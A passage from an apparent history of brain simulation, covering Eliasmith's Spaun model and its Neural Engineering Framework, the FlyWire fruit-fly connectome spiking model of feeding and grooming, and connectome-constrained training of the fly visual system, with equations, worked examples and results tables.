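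Feng and colleagues came closest to a damage test when they compared normal and epileptic versions of their network. In a sample of 5,638 neurons from the region that processes touch, excitatory cells fired steadily in the normal version but in irregular clusters in the epileptic one. The group describes these patterns as consistent with epilepsy but does not compare them with recordings from patients, and it acknowledges a mismatch between the output of spiking simulations and functional MRI.

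A reasonable defense of these simulations is that somebody has to build the software before the data arrive. Apart from the regeneration trick, the efficient ways to store synapses and send spikes will be just as useful for a network with measured wiring. Arkhipov presents the mouse cortex simulation as evidence that simulations of this size are feasible, and says that making them realistic would take far more experimental data and model building.

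## Designing the functions first: Spaun

Blue Brain's modellers started from measured cells and left open what the tissue computes. Eliasmith's group built Spaun (Semantic Pointer Architecture Unified Network) in the opposite order. They proposed what about twenty areas of the brain compute, then calculated the connections that would make simulated neurons compute it. *A Large-Scale Model of the Functioning Brain* (Eliasmith, Stewart and colleagues, 2012) presents the resulting model, which has 2.5 million neurons, all of the leaky integrate-and-fire type. Spaun sees digits and letters through a single fixed eye and can answer only by writing with its arm.

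### How a group of neurons computes a function

The group's method, the Neural Engineering Framework (NEF), treats a population of neurons as a store for a vector, an ordered list of numbers. Two numbers can describe the direction of an arm movement, and fifty can give a compressed description of an image. In the supplement to *A large-scale model of the functioning brain*, every neuron has a preferred direction, the vector for which it fires most strongly. Neuroscientists had long described cells in the motor cortex this way, since each fires most for one direction of movement. Neuron $i$ responds to the vector $x$ with the activity

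$$a_i(x) = G_i[\alpha_i\, e_i \cdot x + J_i]$$

where $e_i$ is the preferred direction, $\alpha_i$ the neuron's sensitivity, $J_i$ a constant background current, and $G_i$ the rule that turns current into spikes. This is the encoding step. To recover the vector from the spikes, the modeller multiplies each neuron's activity by a fixed weighting $d_i$, its decoder, and adds up the results:

$$\hat{x} = \sum_i a_i(x)\, d_i$$

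A computer calculates the decoders that minimise the squared error between the estimate $\hat{x}$ and $x$ over the whole range of $x$.

An example with two idealised neurons shows why this is useful. Suppose they represent a single number $x$ between −1 and 1. Neuron A fires at $100x$ spikes per second when $x$ is positive, and neuron B fires at $-100x$ when $x$ is negative. Otherwise they are silent. With decoders of 0.01 for A and −0.01 for B, the sum is $x$. If $x$ is −0.6, B fires 60 times per second and the estimate is −0.6. If the modeller changes B's decoder to +0.01, the same spikes give 0.6, and the sum is now the absolute value of $x$. The neurons fire as before, but the new decoders read out a function of $x$ instead of $x$ itself. For any function $f$, the modeller replaces $x$ with $f(x)$ in the error and solves for new decoders $d_i^f$, although complicated functions need more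 neurons.

In the network itself, no cell ever calculates the estimate. The modeller folds the decoders of the sending neurons into the connection weights. The weight from neuron $i$ to neuron $j$ in the next population is

$$\omega_{ij} = \alpha_j\, e_j \cdot L\, d_i^f$$

where $L$ is an optional linear operation, such as a rotation. With these weights, the activity of the second population represents $f(x)$. If a population connects back to itself with suitable weights, it can hold a value after the input has gone, which is how Spaun's working memory keeps its contents.

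Eliasmith compares the NEF to a compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for a particular machine. The NEF also takes the place of training. Each optimisation in Spaun used at most 5,000 sample points, so it took several orders of magnitude less computation than training a spiking network to perform the same function. According to the supplement, a brain could not do this calculation. Eliasmith's group has shown that a learning rule based on spikes can produce parts like Spaun's, but the rule needs an error signal, and how a brain could generate and target such signals for a structure this complex remains an open problem.

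### Semantic pointers and binding

Spaun's populations of neurons pass each other semantic pointers, which are compressed vectors that represent a larger body of information. In computing, a pointer is a short address where a program can find some data. A semantic pointer is also short and easy to store, but it is a compressed version of the data itself, so similar things have similar pointers. A network can decompress a pointer to recover much of the original.

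To remember a list, a network has to represent order as well as content. Adding the vectors for 4 and 7 gives the same sum whichever digit came first. Spaun therefore binds each item to a vector for its position before adding. The binding operation is circular convolution, which combines two vectors of length $n$ into a third of the same length:

$$(p \circledast v)_k = \sum_{j=0}^{n-1} p_j\, v_{(k-j) \bmod n}$$

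A vector of four numbers is long enough for an example, although Spaun's are much longer. Let the digit 4 be (1, 1, −1, −1), let 7 be (1, −1, 1, −1), and let 9 be (1, 1, 1, 1). Let position 1 be (0, 1, 0, 0). Binding a vector to position 1 moves all its numbers one place to the right, and the last one wraps round to the front. Position 2 is position 1 bound to itself, (0, 0, 1, 0), which moves everything two places. The list "4, 7" then becomes:

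- 4 in position 1: (−1, 1, 1, −1)
- 7 in position 2: (1, −1, 1, −1)
- the memory, which is their sum: (0, 0, 2, −2)

To find the digit in position 1, the network undoes the shift by moving the memory one place to the left, which gives (0, 2, −2, 0). This doesn't exactly match any digit's vector, so the network finds the closest one. It multiplies this vector by each digit's vector, number by number, and adds up the products. The total is 4 for the digit 4, −4 for 7 and 0 for 9, so the first digit was 4. Moving the memory two places to the left gives (2, −2, 0, 0), whose totals are 0 for the digit 4, 4 for 7 and 0 for 9, so the second digit was 7.

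The recovered vector was inexact because the other item in the list interfered with it. Each extra item adds more interference, while the memory vector stays the same length. Spaun makes its position vectors by repeated binding, as in the example, but starts from a random vector instead of one that produces a simple shift.

The group built the numbers in the same way. ONE is a random vector, TWO is ONE bound to a vector called ADDONE, THREE is TWO bound to ADDONE, and so on. The step from 1 to 2 is therefore the same vector as the step from 6 to 7. To complete the pattern "1 2 3; 5 6 7; 3 4 ?", a part of Spaun calculates the transformation between neighbouring items, keeps a running average, and applies that average to the 4.

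### From an image to a movement of the arm

An image of the letter A followed by a number specifies Spaun's next task. "A3" means that Spaun should remember a list. Spaun then receives each digit as a 28-by-28-pixel image for 150 milliseconds, with a blank of the same length between digits.

A visual network with four layers, representing successive areas of the visual cortex, compresses the 784 pixels into a semantic pointer of 50 numbers. The group trained this network on natural images and handwritten digits, so Spaun's vision is learned. In the 2012 version, only the last layer consisted of spiking neurons, because the available supercomputers could not have held spiking neurons for the other three. The program calculated those layers directly.

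Spaun selects its next step with a model of the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that help an animal choose its next action. One set of cells represents how useful each possible action would be, given the current state of the simulated cortex, and the output cells indicate the selected action. A simulated thalamus then opens the matching routes between areas. During storage, the pointer for the image goes to an area that converts it into the concept of a number, such as TWO. Another network binds the concept to its position and adds it to working memory in the frontal cortex, where the contents fade with a time constant of about five seconds.

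When a question mark appears, the basal ganglia select a different action, which lets information pass from memory to the motor areas. Spaun unbinds the item in position 1 and converts it into a plan for drawing that digit. A controller turns the plan into forces on the joints of the arm, which has mass and inertia. The model repeats this for each position and writes a dash where it can't recover the item. Simulating one second took about 2.5 hours on the cluster.

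The other seven tasks use the same components in different combinations. Because the basal ganglia only control the flow of information between components, adding a task that needs no new cortical parts takes few extra neurons. The pattern-completion task added 900 neurons, while another working memory network would need about 200,000.

### How Spaun compares with people

The table gives the eight tasks and the results that the group reported in 2012.

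| Task | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Copy a digit | A handwritten 4, redrawn in the same style | Examples only |
| Recognise a digit | A handwritten 3, written as a standard 3 | 94% correct; people about 98% |
| Find the best of three gambles | Rewards follow each guess | Choices follow the best option when it changes |
| Recall a list | 3 2 4 3 5 | 17 of 22 human averages lie within the model's confidence intervals |
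| Count on | Start at 3, count 2: 5 | 419 ms per count; people 344 ± 135 ms |
| Answer a question about a list | 4 3 8 6, where is the 4? 1 | No human data |
| Infer which part of a string to keep | 3312 gives 12, 3392 gives 92, so 3342 gives 42 | Answers after 150 ms; people within 2 seconds |
| Complete a pattern | 1 2 3; 5 6 7; 3 4 ? | 75% correct, adjusted to 88%; people 89% |

List recall is the most persuasive of these. Like people, Spaun remembers the first and last items of a list best. This pattern comes from interference between items and from memories fading at different speeds along two pathways, and the group didn't program it in. They had fitted the two parameters that govern the fading to other memory experiments, so the list-recall curve is a fairly independent check on the model.

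The counting speed is also informative because the whole model's timing depends largely on how long the effects of four neurotransmitters last, and the group took those values from laboratory measurements instead of tuning them to the tasks. Spaun's counting times became more variable for longer counts, as people's do.

The comparisons of accuracy are looser. The human score of 98% comes from a report on the US Postal Service's collection of digits, while Spaun read digits from a different collection, MNIST. On the pattern task, the human figure covers only five of the 36 problems in Raven's Progressive Matrices, a standard intelligence test. People choose from eight possible answers, while Spaun must produce its own. To adjust for this, the group assumed that Spaun's wrong answers would still have narrowed the options to two and credited it with half of them, which raised its score from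 75% to about 88% (75% + ½ × 25%). If Spaun had instead guessed among all eight options, the score would have been about 78%. With only 40 runs, its true accuracy before the adjustment could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 88%. Eliasmith, in *Building a Behaving Brain*, says that Spaun does about as well on its version of the test as a person of average intelligence, which is generous given that the human figure covers only five problems.

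Spaun's neurons behave like real ones in some respects. Cells in the model's ventral striatum, a part of the basal ganglia, change their firing during the gambling task much as cells in rats do. But in two of seven areas, the spikes were more regular than in real brains, and firing rates were higher than expected. The group attributes this to the model having too few neurons.

### Bigger and more detailed versions

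Markram dismissed Spaun, saying "It's not a brain model", because its neurons were so simple. In *BioSpaun*, Eliasmith, Gosmann and Choo (2016) responded by replacing the neurons in two parts of the model with multi-compartment neurons that had 20 compartments and nine kinds of ion channel. Digit recognition stayed at 94% after the change in the last visual area. The change also made no observable difference in a frontal area that keeps track of the current task.

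This agrees with the comparisons of detailed and point neurons in Blue Brain's cortex, but the test was fairly easy to pass. The group had scaled the strength of each synapse by its distance from the cell body, so that an arriving spike had about the same effect as in a point neuron. The dendrites therefore had little chance to contribute.

The detailed neurons did let the group simulate a drug, the pufferfish poison tetrodotoxin, which blocks the sodium channels that neurons need to produce spikes. With half the channels blocked in the visual area, the model still read digits almost as well as before, but at 72% its accuracy fell to chance. Blocking about 20% of the channels in the frontal area made the model lose track of its task. It often gave no answer to counting questions, and in list recall it stopped after writing the first digits. Nobody has tested these predictions in an animal,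 and the group called them preliminary.

A second version of the model appeared in a doctoral thesis from the same group. In *Spaun 2.0*, Choo (2018) reports about 6.6 million neurons, 12 tasks and better scores than the original on list recall and on both kinds of pattern task. The new model can adjust its arm movements when an unfamiliar force pushes on the arm, process colour images of 256 by 256 pixels, and follow general instructions. In a March 2023 talk, *How to build a brain*, Eliasmith (2023) put the model at 6.3 million neurons and 20 billion connections. By then, every part ran on spiking neurons and the visual system could sort images into a thousand categories. He still believed it was the largest functional brain model in the world. He also mentioned a company, Applied Brain Research, that uses the group's methods to develop AI.

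### Does Spaun think?

In the talk, Eliasmith called completing patterns "undeniably cognitive". He has a good case under the working definition of cognition, at least within the narrow domain of digits. Spaun stores information, infers relations from it and uses both to complete new patterns. It uses the same network for every task, and no one adjusts the model between tasks. It can also handle some nonsensical questions. When asked which digit was in position zero of a list, it gave no answer and carried on normally with the next task.

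A common objection to Spaun is that its tasks are fixed. The original model cannot learn a completely new task, and its concepts hardly extend beyond the digits 0 to 9. Its connection weights change only in the gambling task. In the two tasks where it infers a rule, it stores what it has learned only as activity that lasts a few seconds. Eliasmith and colleagues acknowledged most of these limitations, but replied that their target was coordination, the ability to use the same areas for different purposes at short notice, which few AI systems had in 2012. Spaun 2.0 weakens the objection further because it can follow instructions, which lets a user specify new tasks without rebuilding the model. But the instructions presumably combine operations that the designers had already built.

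The more serious difficulty is that Spaun's designers built in the structure its cognition depends on. They built the numbers from a vector called ADDONE, which lets Spaun detect that 7 follows 6 in the same way that 2 follows 1. They also chose circular convolution to store lists, and decided which routes the basal ganglia should open at each stage of each task. According to the supplement, the NEF doesn't determine which functions the brain computes, and Spaun's structure is "an independent hypothesis". The NEF can turn a wrong theory of the brain into a working network as easily as a right one.

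Of the tests described earlier in this history, Spaun passes the performance test most clearly. It has scores on most of its tasks, and the group compared several of these with human scores and with chance.

Spaun provides almost no evidence on the wiring test, because its individual connections were never measured. The links between areas follow known anatomy, but the weights were calculated by solving an optimisation problem. Shuffling them would surely destroy Spaun's abilities, but that would show only that the calculated weights matter. It would be more useful to run the same vector operations as an ordinary program, without neurons, and see what changes. The group did this for one prediction, about how similar the brain's activity is when it remembers one item or several, and obtained it from the vectors alone. The timing results, however, depend on the measured properties of synapses.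 In earlier work, the group found that values outside the realistic range spoiled the match.

Spaun handles only some kinds of novelty. It reads handwriting that it was not trained on and solves unfamiliar patterns, but those patterns all consist of digits, and it can't learn a skill that its designers left out.

The damage test has some support, though mostly from models related to Spaun. A larger model of Raven's test, built on the same architecture, does about as well as average people on the full version. Eliasmith's group ran hundreds of copies of it, and their scores formed a bell curve like that of a human population. Removing neurons, as ageing does, moved the whole curve down. Spaun's model of the motor system can also reproduce effects of Parkinson's disease, Huntington's disease and damage to the cerebellum. These results suggest that damaging the model's parts has roughly the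 right effects. But the models match broad patterns in patients and old people, and many different mechanisms could get worse with age.

Spaun is therefore good evidence that spiking neurons, arranged roughly like the areas of a brain, can implement a particular theory of cognition and make some of the mistakes people make. Its algorithms did not come from what was copied from the brain, mainly the coarse anatomy and the properties of synapses, so it provides no evidence that copying neural structure produces cognition.

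### The argument that function has to come first

Eliasmith thinks modellers should start with the functions. He and Oliver Trujillo argued in 2014 that large brain models will deliver their promised benefits only if modellers tie them closely to behaviour and can vary the amount of detail. They worried about projects that insist on one correct level of detail and expect interesting behaviour to emerge from it. In *Building a Behaving Brain*, Eliasmith made the same complaint about the Human Brain Project and IBM's simulations. Because these did not yet "remember, see, move, or learn", he argued, they were difficult to judge by what a brain is for. He added in his 2023 talk that, since brains control bodies, a more complicated model ought to be a better controller.

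Eliasmith starts with simple neurons and adds complexity only when a task requires it, according to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Chris Eliasmith* (2019). Miłkowski reaches a similar position from the philosophy of science. *Explanatory completeness and idealization in large brain simulations* (2015) compares Blue Brain with Spaun and argues that an explanatory model should contain only the details that make a causal difference to what it explains.

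The record so far supports the complaint, since neither Blue Brain's cortex nor the largest networks performed a task of their own. Modelling behaviour also produces predictions that experiments could prove wrong. Spaun predicts, for example, that people who answer questions about a list will make the most mistakes about the items in the middle, whether the question asks for an item or for its position. When Eliasmith wrote the chapter, he knew of no one who had tested this in people.

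The argument is weaker as a reason to give up on copying the brain. Many algorithms can produce the same list of digits, and the people who chose Spaun's algorithms also chose its tasks. Eliasmith answers this worry about overfitting by noting that the parameters stay the same across all eight tasks, which makes it harder to tune the model to any one of them. That is a fair reply about the parameters, but it doesn't cover the model's structure, which the group designed with those tasks in mind.

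Spaun represents about 20 of the roughly 1,000 areas that anatomists distinguish in the brain, and *Modeling brain function* (Rasmussen and Eliasmith, 2013) calls a model of the whole brain a "distant, but achievable" goal. When functions are designed first, adding an area that does something new requires a theory of what that area computes, and for most of the brain no theory is precise enough to turn into connection weights. Sandberg and Bostrom hoped that copying the brain would make such a theory unnecessary, but Spaun does not test that hope.

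## Running the fruit fly's wiring diagram as a spiking network

Spaun's designers decided what each part of their model would compute. Testing whether a copy of a brain can work without such decisions requires wiring from a real brain. In October 2024, *Nature* published a complete wiring diagram of the brain of an adult fruit fly, *Drosophila melanogaster*, along with a spiking model that runs on it. The model has no trained parts and only one adjustable number, and it predicts fairly well which neurons make a fly stick out its mouthparts in response to sugar.

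### Mapping one fly's brain

The wiring diagram, called FlyWire, comes from electron microscope images of a single female fly's brain, which another group had already released. Software traced the neurons in the images, and people then corrected the tracing. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) describes how fly laboratories corrected the neurons that interested them, while teams at Princeton and Cambridge did most of the rest with help from volunteers. The corrections took about 33 person-years. The finished map has 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses between them.

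The real brain has many more synapses than that. Software detected about 130 million, but the map includes only the 42% or so for which both cells are known. The receiving side of a fly synapse usually sits on a fine twig, and many twigs have not been attached to any neuron. A modeller has to hope that the missing synapses are spread fairly evenly.

The model has to be tested on flies other than the one that was mapped, so the tests depend on flies having similar wiring. Where FlyWire overlaps with an earlier partial map from a different fly, the strong connections largely agree. The match is poorer in the mushroom body, which flies need for learning about smells and whose main neurons vary a lot between individuals.

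### From synapse counts to spikes

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) built the 127,400-neuron model in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* from an earlier release of FlyWire. *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila*, which analyzes the same release, reports that most of the neurons missing from it were photoreceptors, the light-sensing cells of the eyes.

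Unlike Blue Brain's cortex, with its many kinds of cell, the fly model uses the same leaky integrate-and-fire unit for every neuron. Each unit has two changing quantities: its voltage $v_i$, and $g_i$, the input that has arrived and not yet faded. They follow the equations

$$\frac{dv_i}{dt} = \frac{g_i - (v_i - V_{\text{rest}})}{T_m}, \qquad \frac{dg_i}{dt} = -\frac{g_i}{\tau}$$

The voltage drifts towards a level $g_i$ above rest, while $g_i$ itself decays towards zero. When neuron $j$ fires, $g_i$ jumps after a short delay by

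$$w_{ji} = s_j\, n_{ji}\, W$$

Here $n_{ji}$ is the number of synapses from $j$ to $i$ in the map, $s_j$ is +1 if neuron $j$ is excitatory and −1 if it is inhibitory, and $W$ is the effect of one synapse.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Resting voltage, and reset after a spike | −52 mV |
| Threshold for a spike | −45 mV |
| Membrane time constant, $T_m$ | 20 ms |
| Synaptic time constant, $\tau$ | 5 ms |
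| Pause after a spike | 2.2 ms |
| Delay between a spike and its effect | 1.8 ms |
| Weight per synapse, $W$ | 0.275 mV |

The signs come from predictions in *Neurotransmitter classification from electron microscopy images at synaptic sites in Drosophila melanogaster* (Eckstein, Bates and colleagues, 2024), made by software that estimates from an image of each synapse which transmitter it releases. Shiu and colleagues counted a neuron as inhibitory if the software assigned more than half of its output sites to GABA or glutamate, and as excitatory otherwise. The excitatory group includes the roughly 7% of neurons that probably release dopamine, serotonin or octopamine, whose effects in a living brain are more complicated.

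$W$ is the model's only free parameter, and the other constants come from earlier fly models and recordings. Shiu and colleagues chose the value of $W$ at which sugar-sensing neurons firing 100 times per second drove MN9 to roughly 80% of its maximum rate. MN9 is a motor neuron that lifts the largest segment of the fly's proboscis (its extendable mouthparts). The calibration therefore partly accounts for MN9's response to sugar in the model, but not for the model's predictions about other tastes or about which cells connect the sugar-sensing neurons to MN9.

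### How much input makes a neuron fire

The equations show how hard it is to make one of these neurons fire. Suppose a neuron at rest receives a single volley, with spikes arriving through many excitatory synapses at once. Its input jumps to a total $G$ and then decays, and the solution for the voltage is

$$v(t) - V_{\text{rest}} = \frac{G\,\tau}{T_m - \tau}\left(e^{-t/T_m} - e^{-t/\tau}\right) = \frac{G}{3}\left(e^{-t/20} - e^{-t/5}\right)$$

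with $t$ in milliseconds. The voltage peaks after about 9 milliseconds at 0.157 times $G$, because most of the input has faded before the slow membrane can follow it. The threshold is 7 mV above rest, so $G$ has to reach 7 ÷ 0.157, or about 44.5 mV. At 0.275 mV per synapse, that takes about 160 synapses. A typical connection between two fly neurons has fewer than ten, which means that more than 16 typical partners would have to fire almost together.

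Sustained input needs far fewer synapses. If the sending neurons each fire 100 times per second, one synapse contributes on average 0.275 × 100 × 0.005, or about 0.14 mV, so about 51 synapses can hold the average voltage at the threshold. The researchers gave their chosen neurons sustained input, with spikes at random times around a set rate, and ran each experiment 30 times for one simulated second. A run took about five minutes on one processor thread.

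### Predicting what makes a fly feed

A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis. This behaviour suits the model because the map includes both the taste neurons and the proboscis motor neurons. Most other routes to the muscles pass through the neck into the nerve cord that controls the legs and wings, and the map stops at the neck.

When Shiu and colleagues stimulated the sugar neurons on the left side of the model, 45 neurons responded at 10 spikes per second, the weakest stimulus, and 455 at 200 spikes per second, the strongest. MN9 fired more strongly on the opposite side, which fits how real flies curve the proboscis towards food. To identify the important neurons, they then stimulated each of the 200 most active neurons alone and, separately, silenced each one while the sugar neurons were firing.

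The researchers compared the predictions with experiments on living flies, some of which they had published before building the model. For the new experiments, they bred flies in which a chosen type of cell carries a light-sensitive protein that lets red light switch the cell on or green light switch it off. They fixed each fly to a glass slide with nail polish and recorded whether it extended its proboscis.

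| Prediction | Agreement with real flies |
|---|---|
| Ten known feeding cell types respond to sugar | 10 of 10 |
| Each of the ten can activate MN9 by itself | 8 of 10 |
| Silencing any of five essential types weakens the response to sugar by more than 20% | 3 of 5 |
| Six cell types are necessary for the response to water | 5 of 6 |
| Five other water-responsive types are unnecessary | 4 of 5 |
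| Which of 106 cell types raise the rostrum when activated | 101 of 106 |

The last row comes from a screen of cell types in the fly's feeding region, with ten flies for each type. Only 14 of the 106 types raised the rostrum, so answering "no" every time would have given the right answer for 92, or 87%. The model was right about 101, only nine more. More impressively, it predicted that 11 types would raise the rostrum and was right about ten.

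The group also made an unexpected prediction about taste. Ir94e neurons, a class of taste neurons named after a receptor they carry, respond to low concentrations of salt, and earlier work had suggested that their activity attracts flies. In the model, these neurons inhibited MN9, but unlike bitter-sensing neurons, they could not shut it down when the sugar signal was strong. The group then activated each class with light in real flies. Both classes reduced the response to weak sugar water, but only the bitter neurons abolished the response to strong sugar water.

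The model also predicted that the sugar and water pathways share many neurons. At stimulus levels that activated MN9 equally, sugar activated 377 neurons and water 391, with 250 in common. When the group silenced the sugar neurons, fewer flies extended their proboscis to water, a role in drinking that nobody had shown before.

### Grooming as an independent check

A fly cleans its antennae when touch-sensitive neurons at their base detect a disturbance. The group stimulated 147 of these neurons in the model, keeping the connection weight they had calibrated using the fly's response to sugar. All four cell types that earlier laboratory work had found to carry the signal towards the nerve cord became active. The group then tested which of the responding neurons could activate one of the two output types. Two of the other three types could, and two others had a weak effect.

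The more informative test involved two subgroups of touch neurons, JO-CE and JO-F. Both connect directly to aBN1, a cell that triggers grooming, with 103 and 78 synapses respectively. In the simulation only JO-CE strongly activated aBN1, although the direct connections suggest that both should, and recordings from living flies showed the same difference. JO-F also excites three cells that appear to inhibit aBN1, which may explain the result. Silencing those three cells in the simulation let JO-F activate aBN1, but Shiu and colleagues had not yet tested this in flies. The result shows why it is worth simulating a connectome as well as reading it, because the effect depends on several connections acting at once.

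### What the 91% figure counts

Shiu and colleagues compared 164 of the model's predictions with experiments, and 91% agreed. Each prediction concerns one cell type or one group of sensory neurons, such as whether a cell responds to water or whether activating it raises the rostrum. Without the screen of 106 cell types, in which most of the correct answers were "no", agreement was 84%. The lower figure better reflects how the model does on questions whose answers are hard to guess.

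In March 2026, Andregg announced in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* that his company, Eon Systems, had connected the model to a simulated body and that the resulting fly had "91% behavior accuracy". He gave no measurement of behaviour to support this. The figure appears to be the one from 2024, which does not measure how closely a simulated fly behaves like a real one. Two days later, the company left it out of its technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (Eon Systems, 2026), which lists Shiu as a member of the team.

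The 91% accuracy holds up reasonably well when the assumptions change. Raising $W$ by 30% lowered it to 88%, and cutting $W$ by 30% lowered it to 85%, although the group adjusted the sensory input to compensate, and with the weaker synapses water was much less able to activate MN9. Making inhibition 50% stronger or weaker lowered accuracy by two or three percentage points. Whether synapses were treated as excitatory or inhibitory mattered more. Glutamate can be either in flies, and when the group treated it as excitatory throughout, bitter taste and Ir94e neurons no longer inhibited MN9, and false alarms in the screen rose from 1% to 16%.

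The weight may also suit only one map. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, ran the same equations on a different fly's wiring and kept $W$ at 0.275 mV. Sugar neurons activated MN9 only when they fired 200 times per second, and even then MN9 fired only about twice per second. Water neurons did not activate it at all. Maps differ in how many real synapses they capture, so a weight that compensates for missing synapses in one may be wrong for another.

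### What the model leaves out

Unlike a living brain, the model has no spontaneous activity, so no neuron fires until a researcher stimulates something. An inhibitory cell therefore has no effect unless something else is already driving its targets. The researchers' best guess is that this is why the model was wrong about a cell type called Phantom. Phantom inhibits a cell that inhibits one of the main routes to MN9. In a fly, activating Phantom would lift that inhibition and the proboscis would extend, but in the model the inhibiting cell is already silent, so activating Phantom changes nothing.

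Some neurons pass current directly to each other through electrical synapses, whose pores, called gap junctions, are too small to see in FlyWire's images. The fly's escape jump depends on one such synapse, between a large neuron called the giant fibre and the motor neuron for the jump muscle. Minnick and colleagues found that their map had too few chemical synapses to carry the signal. It got through only after they added a connection by hand to stand in for the electrical synapse.

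**Neuromodulators.** Activating or silencing a cell type called Usnea strongly affects feeding in real flies, but in the model it was neither necessary nor sufficient for feeding. The researchers suspected that Usnea acts through neuropeptides, small signalling proteins that the model leaves out. When they reduced, only in Usnea cells, the activity of a gene needed to process neuropeptides, the flies behaved as though Usnea had been silenced.

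The model cannot learn, because its synaptic weights never change, and it cannot become hungry. Earlier experiments by the group showed that hunger acts mainly on the sugar-sensing neurons and a few cells they contact, so a researcher could imitate a hungry fly by driving those neurons harder. The researcher would have to set the level of hunger, since the model does not compute it from the time since the last meal.

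The model also ignores the shapes of neurons. Shiu and colleagues consider its absolute firing rates unreliable, so they compare broad differences between conditions instead. Zanichelli and colleagues, who include Shiu, still regard inferring function directly from structure as an unsolved problem.

### A copied reflex

The wiring test is the model's clearest success. With the real connectome, sugar neurons firing 100 times per second activated MN9 in every run. When the researchers randomly shuffled the connection weights, the same stimulation activated MN9 in only one of 100 networks. The interface is unlikely to explain the difference, because the researchers choose which sensory neurons fire and read the result directly from a motor neuron. However, their shuffle preserved only the overall distribution of weights, making it a looser control than full rewiring. They had also tuned $W$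 on the real connectome, which gave the real wiring some advantage. Minnick and colleagues used the stricter control in their replication, and MN9 did not fire in the rewired networks at any stimulus level.

The model also did well on the damage test. Silencing cells in the model and in flies gave the same result for nine of the 11 cell types in the water experiments, but for only three of the five in the sugar pathway. Blue Brain's layer 4 experiment was similar, but it silenced a whole class of cells in a circuit that produced no behaviour, whereas the fly researchers could watch the fly's proboscis for a response.

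The model handles inputs that were not used to calibrate it, including touch, water and the Ir94e neurons, but it fails the learning part of the novelty test. The performance test hardly applies, because the model has no body and no task. Its accuracy in the screen can be compared with guessing, but it produces no score that could be compared with a fly's. The group's recordings from living flies begin to provide the internal comparison that the Carboncopies Foundation asks for, but only for a handful of cell types.

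Extending the proboscis for sugar and holding back when food is bitter are both reflexes under the working definition of cognition, but the simulation did copy part of the fly's brain. Shiu and colleagues had to know which neurons taste sugar, which one lifts the rostrum, and how strongly the sugar neurons should drive it. They did not have to specify what the cells in between do, and the simulation correctly identified many of those cells. This is better evidence for Sandberg and Bostrom's hypothesis than anything Blue Brain produced, though it comes from short pathways whose two ends biologists had already found. For a memory or a decision, biologists would often not know which neurons to stimulate or which ones to read the result from.

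## Training the properties that a wiring diagram leaves out

Shiu and colleagues gave every neuron in their fly model the same threshold and every synapse the same strength. Real neurons differ in threshold and real synapses differ in strength, but a connectome does not record these differences. Some researchers therefore keep the measured wiring fixed and use a training algorithm to set the missing values, so that the model performs a task or reproduces recordings. These models can be more accurate, but it is harder to tell how much of their behavior comes from the wiring.

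### One wiring diagram, several behaviours

The article *Connectomes* calls a connectome-based simulation "a twin of the wiring" that runs under assumed dynamics. A single neuron is enough to show how much those assumptions matter. Suppose a neuron connects back to itself through $N$ excitatory synapses, each of strength $\alpha$, and receives an input $e$. Its activity $V$ follows

$$\tau \frac{dV}{dt} = -V + \alpha N V + e$$

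If $\alpha N$ is below 1, the activity settles at $e/(1-\alpha N)$, with a time constant of $\tau/(1-\alpha N)$. Suppose $N$ is 10 and $\tau$ is 20 milliseconds. With $\alpha$ at 0.05, the neuron doubles its input and has a time constant of 40 milliseconds. With $\alpha$ at 0.09, it multiplies its input by ten and has a time constant of 200 milliseconds. With $\alpha$ at 0.11, the activity grows without limit. An electron microscope would show the same ten synapses in all three cases.

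The same difficulty arises in real nervous systems. Minnick and colleagues point out that in the worm *C. elegans*, signals spread between neurons differently from what the anatomy predicts. Theorists, including Beiran and Litwin-Kumar, have studied how far a connectome determines activity in recurrent networks, which contain loops like the one above. According to the summary of this theory in *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap*, fixed wiring often permits many kinds of activity, but recordings from a small subset of neurons can show which kind is correct.

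In the one-neuron example, a brief recording of how quickly the activity settles would reveal $\alpha$. In a larger network, each recorded cell's activity also carries information about the unrecorded cells that drive it, and the connectome shows which cells those are. The number of cells that must be recorded varies between circuits and probably depends mainly on how many independent patterns the activity contains, since recording several cells that always rise and fall together provides little more information than recording one.

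### Training a fly's visual system to detect motion

The best-known attempt to learn these missing values by training uses the fly's optic lobe, the part of its brain that processes signals from the eye. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) chose a circuit that biologists had already studied intensively so that they could check their model against recordings from many of the circuit's cells.

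A fly's eye has roughly 700 to 900 lenses, and behind each one is a column of neurons that varies little across the eye. The group worked out the typical connections within and between columns from two partial electron-microscope reconstructions containing 1,801 neurons in total. They repeated this pattern over 721 columns to make a network of 45,669 neurons of 64 types, with about 1.5 million connections. Like Blue Brain's cortex, the network represents a typical animal rather than a particular one. The group took the sign of most connections, excitatory or inhibitory, from data on which genes each cell type uses, and guessed the transmitter for a minority of types.

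Many neurons in this part of the brain do not spike. They release more transmitter as their voltage rises, so the model represents them with continuous voltages. For a neuron $i$ of type $a$, which receives input from neurons $j$ of various types $b$, the voltage follows

$$\tau_a \frac{dV_i}{dt} = -V_i + V_a^{\text{rest}} + e_i + \sum_j \alpha_{ab}\,\sigma_{ab}\,N_{ij}\,f(V_j)$$

Here $e_i$ is the light signal, which only the photoreceptors receive, and $f$ is zero for negative voltages and increases linearly above zero. The synapse counts $N_{ij}$ and the signs $\sigma_{ab}$ stay fixed at their measured values. Training sets the time constant $\tau_a$, the resting voltage $V_a^{\text{rest}}$ and the strength of one synapse, $\alpha_{ab}$. All connections from one type to another share one value of $\alpha_{ab}$, so ten synapses are twice as strong as five, but the strength of a synapse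 can differ between pairs of types.

That leaves 734 free parameters: 65 time constants, 65 resting voltages and 604 synapse strengths. (There are 65 rather than 64 because one very large cell behaves as two separate parts.) Lappalainen and colleagues calculated how many parameters they would have had to fit with fewer assumptions. Each row of the table keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

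| Assumption added | Numbers to fit |
|---|---|
| Any neuron may connect to any other | about 2.2 billion |
| Every column has the same connections | about 3 million |
| Connections reach at most five columns | about 385,000 |
| Only the 604 observed pairs of types connect | about 55,000 |
| Strength is proportional to the number of synapses | 734 |

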